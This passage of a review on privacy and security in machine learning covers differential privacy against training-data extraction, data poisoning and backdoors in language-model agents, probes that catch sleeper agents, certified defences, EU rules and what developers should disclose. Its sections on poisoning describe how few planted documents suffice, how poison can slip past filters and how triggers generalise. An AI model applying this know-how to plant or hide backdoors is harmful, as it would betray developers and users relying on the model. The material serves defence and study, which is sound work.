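The attacker recovered no secrets from any model trained with differential privacy, even secrets that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee is far too weak to explain this for text repeated that often, so the result is evidence only about the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. The sample was also small. Only 80 secrets appeared 50 times, and recovering none of them is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 3.7%.

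Membership tests can't replace this kind of test. Noor and colleagues found that scores which separated training examples from new ones did not reliably identify the secrets an attacker could extract. Canaries also have to resemble the data that matters. A developer who plants each canary once will learn little about the risk to a customer whose address appears in 30 support tickets.

The protection made some models much less accurate. LLaMA-3.2-1B's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 76.0% at sorting news articles, and from 79.5% to 47.2% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing among that test's three possible answers would give about 33%.

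Developers can also apply differential privacy to pre-training. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained Google's one-billion-weight model of the same name this way, with $\varepsilon$ of at most 2. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages, and it never reproduced the next 50, even approximately. Earlier Gemma models all had detectable memorisation.

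| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Sinha and colleagues compare VaultGemma's usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Differential privacy may not account for the whole gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe.

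VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For text that appears in seven sequences, the limit on $\varepsilon$ is in effect 14 instead of 2. Removing duplicates before training would give such text stronger protection at the same $\varepsilon$.

### Why ordinary benchmarks miss backdoors

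Testing for poisoning is harder, because the developer doesn't know what behaviour to look for. Benchmarks rarely help, since they almost never contain the trigger. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained performed about as well as unpoisoned ones, even on the task they were built for. After all training stages, the poisoned 4B models chose the right command-line program 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned model.

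#### Checking where the data came from

The earliest check is to record where each item came from, when the developer collected it, and whether it still matches its published hash. If a source later turns out to be malicious, these provenance records let the developer find the affected items and the models trained on them. The records can't show that a source was honest. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight.

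Filtering the text is difficult when an attack needs only a fixed number of documents. If 250 are enough and a filter catches 99% of the poison, an attacker who plants 25,000 documents still gets 250 through. The most effective poison in Hu and colleagues' experiments also read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter would have few unusual features to detect.

#### Poisoning a copy on purpose

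In a deliberate poisoning trial, a developer plants a harmless backdoor in a copy of the training data, runs the full training process, and checks whether the backdoor survives. Because the developer knows the trigger, they can measure directly how often it works. The trial shows how well the filters and later training stages remove that kind of poison, but not whether someone else has already poisoned the real data.

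A weak trial makes a model look safer than it is, as a badly adjusted inversion attack does. If Hu and colleagues had tested only poison written as conversations, they might have concluded that later training removes backdoors. Their results also varied so much between runs that one trial is not enough.

The number of attempts matters too. One lightly poisoned model issued the command in 0.07% of attempts, so someone who tried the correct trigger 1,000 times would have had only about an even chance of seeing the command at least once.

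#### Scanning a finished model

A developer who has downloaded a base model can't inspect its training data, but can search the model for a trigger. For an image classifier, they look for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class, and repeat this for every class. A class that needs a far smaller patch than the others is suspicious. The search resembles model inversion, but reconstructs a trigger instead of a face.

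This works best when the trigger is small and there are few classes. With a language model, the tester would have to search through possible strings and guess what the backdoor does. An ordinary string is especially hard to find because it doesn't look like a trigger. The trigger may also be a group of related strings. Hu and colleagues' backdoor worked about as well with related strings that had never appeared in the poisoned data (92.0%) as with those that had (92.2%), so blocking a list of known triggers wouldn't stop it.

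Another approach examines a model's internal activations while it reads a prompt. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) used a simple classifier on these activations to predict almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They had planted the backdoors themselves. The method detects a backdoor only when the prompt triggers it, so it is more useful for monitoring a model in use than for clearing one before release.

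#### Defences with a proof

Certified defences guarantee that a limited amount of poison can't change an answer. One method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and returns the answer with the most votes. The rule that assigns an example to a part must depend only on that example, so that a poisoned example can affect only one model.

Suppose 70 of 100 models classify an image as a stop sign and 30 as a speed-limit sign. Each poisoned example can change at most one vote. Nineteen could narrow the result to 51 to 49, and 20 could produce a tie. The answer is therefore certified against 19 poisoned examples, whatever they contain.

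The drawback is that each model is trained on only a hundredth of the data. To certify an answer against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, even if they all gave the same answer. Training that many is possible for small classifiers but unrealistic for large language models.

Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because it restricts how much any one training example can affect the model. If an unpoisoned model would show some behaviour with a probability of 0.01%, one poisoned example at $\varepsilon = 2$ can raise this to at most about 0.07%, ignoring $\delta$. With 250 poisoned examples, the calculated upper bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the probability.

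None of these checks can show that a large language model has no backdoors. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controlling what an agent can do, for example by running its commands in an isolated environment and asking a person to confirm risky ones. These controls work even when nobody knows the trigger, but they protect only the users who run the agent with them, and a developer who publishes the weights can't make users do that.

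### What European regulators ask developers to show

In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024, which sets out when a model counts as anonymous. A model trained on personal data qualifies only if the developer can show that it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the model, and very unlikely that queries could produce such data, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

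The form of release therefore affects whether a model can legally be considered anonymous. A model that anyone can download faces more attackers, with more methods, than one that only a company's employees can use. The EDPB asks authorities to look at how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether the developer used techniques such as differential privacy, and how the model performed against attacks including membership inference, inversion and extraction of training text. If the documentation doesn't support a claim of anonymity, an authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

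The opinion sets no maximum success rate or value of $\varepsilon$, which leaves room for judgement. But the NegLS model shows that a result from one attack at its published settings would only weakly support such a claim.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It may be difficult to protect a face recogniser against both of the last two if Smith and colleagues are right that defences against inversion tend to make a model easier to fool.

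These duties do not apply yet, because amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk requirements, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. But the EDPB's opinion interprets data protection law already in force, so a developer who wants to call a model anonymous needs the evidence now.

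## Deciding what to publish and to whom

Attack tests give a developer a rough idea of a model's exposure, but the developer still has to choose which details to publish. Publishing nothing would give attackers the least information. Computer security specialists have long warned against relying on secrecy, but that warning applies to some parts of a machine-learning model more than others.

### The case against secrecy

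In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. Only the key, a short secret that the sender and receiver share, has to stay hidden. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle to security in general, holding that a system should stay secure even when attackers know its design.

Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, apply the principle to AI. They grant that hiding details can slow attackers, who first have to work out how the system operates. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because hiding a flaw doesn't remove it and can give a developer a false sense of safety. Publication lets outsiders find the flaw and report it. But Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier, who cautions that openness helps only if people study the code and developers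 fix problems promptly. People often don't study it. In the GradLock experiment, only one of 30 students found the malicious code.

Kerckhoffs's principle works because the key is separate from the design, so a system's owners can replace a leaked key and keep using the system. Hall and colleagues point out that a trained model has no such clean separation, because its training data helps determine how it behaves. Its weights may therefore contain private records. A hospital can't replace a patient's medical history as it would a leaked password, and it can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Hintersdorf and colleagues similarly note that deleting personal information from a website usually removes it from public view, but a model trained on the old page may still reveal it.

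Anonymised datasets show both the benefits and the harms of openness. Organisations once published census data and Netflix viewing histories with the names removed, and researchers later identified some of the people. Hall and colleagues credit this research with making organisations more careful, since warnings had little effect until someone demonstrated an attack. But nobody could withdraw the data already published. This makes software a poor comparison, because a software company can send out a repair. Hall and colleagues mention AI researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI, since its vulnerabilities are also hard to fix.

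Despite these risks, Hintersdorf and colleagues favour publishing models, particularly large language models and image generators. They argue that outsiders can then inspect the models for problems and adapt them to new uses with less data. This is a judgement, as they don't measure the benefits against the harms. Their argument also applies poorly to a small model trained on medical records, because they consider public weights especially helpful to privacy attackers when the training data is private.

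Kerckhoffs's principle fits defences against poisoning more closely. File hashes and Wikipedia's proposed waiting period would work even if the attacker knew all about them. The date of the next crawl resembles a key, since a developer can easily keep it secret and change it if it leaks. Differential privacy also fits, because a developer can publish the whole method and keep only the random noise secret.

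The comparison with computer security fits less well for filters that score the quality of a page. Hall and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people aim for it, and they know of no good parallel in computer security. In the tarpit experiment, for example, changing only the punctuation greatly affected how many pages passed the filter.

### Revealing that a model has a defence

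A developer may also wonder whether to announce that a model has a defence at all. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured how announcing this affects the success of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a finished model misclassify them. Their attacker designs the alterations on a surrogate, a model that stands in for the developer's, and must choose whether the surrogate has a defence. They tested nine attacks on 92 models without defences and 89 with them. The table shows the average share of images that the developer's model misclassified.

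| Images | Developer's model | Surrogate without a defence | Surrogate with a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No defence | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defence | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet | No defence | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet | Defence | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attackers did better when their surrogate matched the developer's model. Attacks using a matching surrogate raised the ordinary error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 8.1 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for attacks using a surrogate without a defence.

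However, an attacker can often guess the right choice. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to compare an attacker who knows whether the model has a defence with one who has to work it out. Knowing gave the attacker an average advantage of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also choose the best of nine attacks, knowing gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

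The table suggests why the advantage is so small. On CIFAR-10, a model with a defence makes fewer errors whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the attacker can assume that a sensible developer uses a defence. On ImageNet, a model without a defence does slightly better when the attacker's surrogate has one, so the attacker is a little uncertain about what the developer will choose.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that hiding a defence benefits the developer. Their figures support this, but the benefit is small and they studied neither poisoning nor inversion. For inversion, naming the defence might save an attacker some trial and error, since Smith and colleagues had to adjust their attack to get around particular defences. This would matter most for a service that limits queries, because an attacker who has the weights can try every adjustment anyway.

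### How much developers disclose

The latest broad survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). It covers foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on, and scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Companies disclosed especially little about training data. On average, they met 31% of the indicators on how they acquired it and 15% of those on its properties, such as size and mix of languages. Eight companies met none of the five indicators on properties. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

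The average a year earlier was 58, and *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites the fall as evidence that companies haven't become more open. The drop is hard to interpret because Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged, made several others stricter and scored a different group of companies. The decline in cooperation is easier to establish. Stanford CRFM, the research centre that runs the index, reports on its website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

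*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) tracks how disclosure changes from one release to the next. It scores the pre-training of 41 models or groups of models on 24 of the index's indicators. Those with public weights but little else averaged 5.19 out of 24. Those that also came with substantial access to code and data averaged 16.07, though the difference partly follows from how the two groups are defined. In 24 comparisons between successive releases, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times.

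Meta's report on Llama 1 named the data sources and the share of the training data that came from each. The Llama 3.1 report explained how the data was processed in more detail than the Llama 2 report, but gave no comparable list of sources. Details of the filters may be more useful than an old list of sources to a poisoner who owns whole web pages, but an auditor looking for poisoned data needs the sources.

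Islam and Zaman caution that a lower score doesn't prove that a developer withdrew anything, because a new report may not mention that an earlier description still applies. They also chose which models to include and used ChatGPT for the first round of scoring, although both checked the results.

Among the 27 entries with public weights but limited access to other materials, 23 gave the size of the training data, five met the indicator on how the developer acquired it, and one met the indicator on public datasets. These developers had released the weights, which help an attacker attempting model inversion most and which nobody can withdraw, but had given outsiders little help in checking for poisoned data. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found a similar gap. Of the 39 models it reviewed, 51.3% had no information about measures against unsuitable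 training data, and only seven had full documentation of how the developer selected and prepared the data.

#### Reasons for withholding information

Wan and colleagues think copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. The researchers also suggest that companies see their computing resources as a competitive advantage and fear that reporting risks could increase their liability. The companies themselves may give different reasons.

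Some companies gave reasons for not taking part. One said it wasn't an AI developer, another that this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses, and a third that its team was too busy. The index gives little support to the claim about business customers, since its three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

Anthropic and Google cited security as a reason for withholding some items. Yet both were among the eight companies that described how they protect their weights from theft, and Wan and colleagues believe that a description at this level of detail reduces security little or not at all. A company that gives security as its reason should be able to name the attack that disclosure would help. For example, hiding the size of a training corpus does little against a poisoner who needs the same number of documents whatever the corpus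 size.

### Options between publication and secrecy

A developer can show an item to some people and not others, publish it later, or publish a less detailed version.

A vetted auditor working under a confidentiality agreement could attack the weights directly, search the data for expired domains and check the filters. Such access seems to be rare, or at least rarely documented. Wan and colleagues found that only Amazon and IBM disclosed whether they gave outsiders special access and roughly how many people had it. Legal transparency rules don't make up for this lack of access. None of the rules and proposals reviewed in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) requires developers to disclose weights or to measure how much a particular work influenced a model's output.

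An audit loses some of the benefit of public scrutiny, because fewer people look and the developer usually chooses them. Hall and colleagues report that many AI services' terms forbid or discourage research into vulnerabilities, and that some researchers were told to remove parts of their findings. An auditor's contract should therefore allow them to publish their conclusions, even if they must leave out private records and the details of an unfixed flaw.

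A developer can offer a search service that lets people check whether a particular text is in the corpus, without publishing the corpus. Islam and Zaman cite a tool of this kind called Data Portraits. Such a service would suit an author who wants to know whether a model was trained on their book. It would be a very bad choice for medical records, because it would let a membership inference attacker confirm whether a record is in the corpus, which they can normally only guess.

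**Delayed data lists.** A list of sources helps a poisoner only if the developer will collect from those sources again. Suppose a developer crawls the web every January and publishes its January 2026 list in February 2027. The list comes too late to influence the 2027 crawl, but a poisoner can still use it to guess where the developer will look in 2028, so delay works best when the sources change. Auditors should get the list earlier, in confidence, because people may already be using a poisoned model in the year before it is published. The benefit of delay is inferred from how poisoning works and has not been measured.

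Coarse summaries, which give broad categories and dates, suit readers who want a general idea of what a model was trained on, but an auditor tracing a particular poisoned page needs more detail. The summaries that California and the EU require are mostly coarse.

Query limits work best when a service also returns less information per answer. Suppose each account can send 1,000 queries a day. P2I, the attack that uses full scores, took about 130,000 queries to reconstruct 300 faces, so it would need 130 days. LOKT, which uses only labels, took about 12.6 million, so it would need more than 34 years. But an attacker with 100 accounts could finish P2I in less than two days and LOKT in about four months. The developer therefore has to limit each account and also look for accounts working together.

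A developer can stage a release by offering the model as a service before publishing the weights. Wan and colleagues found that seven companies described the stages of their releases. Google, for example, may begin with internal tests, then give access to trusted outsiders and a small share of users. If someone finds a leak during these stages, the developer can still add a filter or withdraw the model.

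### Publishing research on attacks

Researchers face a similar choice when they discover an attack. In October 2025, Anthropic published a summary of Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can plant a backdoor. Anthropic acknowledged that publishing the finding might encourage attackers but argued that defenders would benefit more. A poisoner has to choose the poison before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. Developers also need to know that adding clean data may not protect them.

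Anthropic also argued that the number 250 is of limited use to attackers, whose main difficulty is getting text into the training data at all. An attacker who could guarantee that one page would be included could make that page longer.

The first argument is sound but limited: a defender who moves second still has to find the poison. The second is weaker for an attacker who posts comments, because the number of poisoned documents required determines how many pages they have to try. The example of a longer page is also hard to reconcile with Souly and colleagues' suspicion that a backdoor needs a certain number of separate updates, since one long page might not provide them unless the developer's software splits it into several training examples.

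Publication still seems justified. Many developers train on web text, and the researchers couldn't have warned all of them privately. The tested backdoor also did little harm, since it only produced gibberish. Defenders benefit mostly from knowing the number of poisoned documents, so the case for publishing a detailed recipe is weaker, though other researchers need some of that detail to check the result.

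When an attack affects a few identifiable organisations, researchers can use coordinated disclosure. They report the flaw privately, give the organisations time to fix it, and then publish. Hall and colleagues contrast this with full disclosure, which gives attackers and defenders the details at the same time. They say coordinated disclosure is widely regarded as best practice in computer security, though people still argue about how long to wait before publishing.

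Coordinated disclosure works well when someone can fix the problem. Reports from Carlini and colleagues led dataset maintainers to adopt hashes, and OpenAI and Google to change their interfaces. But a report doesn't guarantee a fix, as Ahmed and colleagues found when they reported extracting books. Delaying publication achieves much less once people have downloaded a model's weights, because the developer can correct only future versions.

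Researchers may also be unsure whom to tell. If a model reveals someone's medical record, they could notify the developer, the hospital that owned the data or the patient. Hall and colleagues note that these parties' interests may conflict. A developer might want time to investigate, while a patient might want the model taken down that day. The developer should usually be told first, since only the developer can shut down a service, but the people affected shouldn't have to wait until a paper appears.

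### A hospital releasing an image classifier

Suppose a hospital has trained a classifier to identify lung diseases from its patients' chest X-rays and wants other hospitals to use it. No class corresponds to one person, so ordinary inversion would probably produce only a typical X-ray of a disease. Membership inference is a bigger concern, because it could reveal that someone was a patient. Outsiders can't add images to the hospital's archive, so a poisoner would have to tamper with the base model or the training code.

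| Item | Attack it affects | Who benefits from disclosure | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Membership inference and reconstruction, with unlimited attempts | Other hospitals; researchers | Give copies to named hospitals under contract. A public release would be irreversible. |
| Architecture | Attacks that use a surrogate | Researchers reviewing the model | Publish. An attacker could probably guess a standard design. |
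| Scores | Membership inference; inversion with fewer queries | Doctors, who need to know when the model is unsure | Show rounded scores to doctors. Leave them out of any public demonstration. |
| Explanations | Membership inference; reconstruction of the X-ray a doctor submitted | Doctors and patients questioning a result | Show the doctor a coarse heat map and store it as a medical record. Never show training images as examples. |
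| Data sources | Membership inference, if the description singles out a small group | Doctors judging whether the model suits their patients | Publish the hospital, the scanner types and broad patient statistics. Merge small groups. |
| Collection dates | Membership inference, if the attacker knows when someone had an X-ray | Users checking whether the data is out of date | Publish the years only. Users rarely need the days. |
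| Filtering rules | Poisoning, but outsiders have nowhere to plant images | Researchers checking which patients the hospital left out | Publish in full. The risk is very small. |
| Training recipe | Reconstruction by someone who knows nearly every other record | Researchers; auditors checking privacy claims | Publish the settings and any privacy guarantee. Keep the random seed secret, because reviewers can assess the method without it. |
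| Base model | Distribution of tampered copies before the next version | Hospitals that need to know whether a security warning affects them | Publish the name, version and checksum, so that users can check for known problems. |
| Earlier versions | Recovery of added or deleted records | Researchers repeating old results | Withdraw them and ask partners to delete their copies. Comparing versions could expose a deleted record. |

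The weights are the hardest item to decide on. The hospital could keep them and run the classifier as a service, but other hospitals would then have to send it their patients' X-rays. Sharing the weights under contract avoids that, but a contract can't stop a thief or a careless employee, so the hospital should test the model as if the weights will leak.

Public release would be easier to defend if the hospital trained the model with differential privacy, treating all of a patient's X-rays as one record, and found it still accurate enough to use. The hospital should also run the adjusted attacks. If the classifier recognised individual patients' faces, even a service that returned only a name would give an attacker enough to search for an image resembling the patient, so the hospital should let only a small number of staff use it.

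Naming the base model partly conflicts with keeping the starting weights secret. The risk is reasonable here because few attackers could know enough of the other X-rays to use those weights, while a tampered base model could expose patients at every hospital that builds on it.

The choices about sources and filters depend on the archive being closed. If the hospital later retrains on X-rays from partner hospitals, someone at a partner could add poisoned images. The hospital should then keep its automatic checks on incoming images confidential but still publish which kinds of patient it excludes.

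### A laboratory releasing a language model

Another example is a laboratory that has trained a chatbot on Common Crawl, pages it crawled itself, and fine-tuning examples from paid contractors. It wants to publish the weights and plans to collect new pages for a successor. Anyone can write a web page, so this laboratory must worry about poisoning much more than the hospital does. Most of its pre-training text is already public, which lowers the harm from extraction but doesn't eliminate it.

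| Item | Attack it affects | Who benefits from disclosure | Choice and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Extraction of memorised text | Researchers, businesses and authors looking for their own work | Publish after a trial as a service, provided that tests reveal no private records. Outside inspection is valuable, but the laboratory can't undo the release. |
| Architecture | Poisoning that uses a surrogate | Anyone who runs the model | Publish. People can't use the weights without it. |
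| Log probabilities | Measuring memorisation; recovering hidden prompts | Researchers and authors | Anyone with the weights can compute them. Turn them off by default on the laboratory's own service to protect hidden prompts. |
| Data sources | Poisoning of the successor | Authors, auditors and customers | Name public datasets and publish file hashes. List the domains from its own crawl after the next collection ends, when the list is less useful to a poisoner. |
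| Collection dates | Edits made just before a snapshot | Auditors ruling out known poison | Publish past months and keep future schedules secret. Auditors don't need the future dates. |
| Filtering rules | Poisoning with pages written to pass the filters | Researchers studying what the filters remove | Publish the purpose of every filter. Show the current cut-off scores to auditors and publish them once they are out of use, because page owners could test against them. |
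| Training recipe | Poisoning, though the main pre-training attacks worked without it | Researchers repeating the work | Publish. Secrecy would offer little protection. |
| Base version of the chatbot | Easier extraction; search for substitute fine-tuning data | Researchers and other developers | Publish, unless the fine-tuning examples contain private conversations. The base version is useful for research and adaptation. |
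| Earlier versions | Comparison of changes between releases | Researchers | Keep them available unless one reveals private records. Large retrained models are hard to compare in this way. |

Tests of whether the model reveals private records must measure the worst cases as well as the average. Before training, the laboratory should remove duplicates from the data and plant test secrets, repeating some more often than others. After training, it should try to extract these secrets from the model, along with real addresses and telephone numbers from the training data. Running the model as a service for a few months gives outside researchers a chance to find leaks these tests missed while the laboratory can still withdraw it.

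Once a developer makes a model's weights public, many of the other restrictions stop working, because anyone can calculate log probabilities or remove a filter that blocks copyrighted text. The developer therefore has to decide about the weights first. If it keeps them private, it can reconsider each of the other restrictions separately.

Publishing the filters also lets outsiders find problems unrelated to security. Islam and Zaman cite earlier research on C4, a public web corpus, which found that its filters had disproportionately removed text associated with minorities. Outsiders can't find this kind of problem if they know only that the developer removed "low-quality" pages. The developer can describe what its filters are for, publish figures on what they remove, and reveal the exact cut-off scores later.

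Some defences, such as removing user comments and checking files against their hashes, don't need secrecy. If the laboratory relies mainly on these, it can be more open about its sources. An attacker who owns a website could still write a page that passes every filter, so the laboratory should also run a deliberate poisoning trial before it trains the successor.
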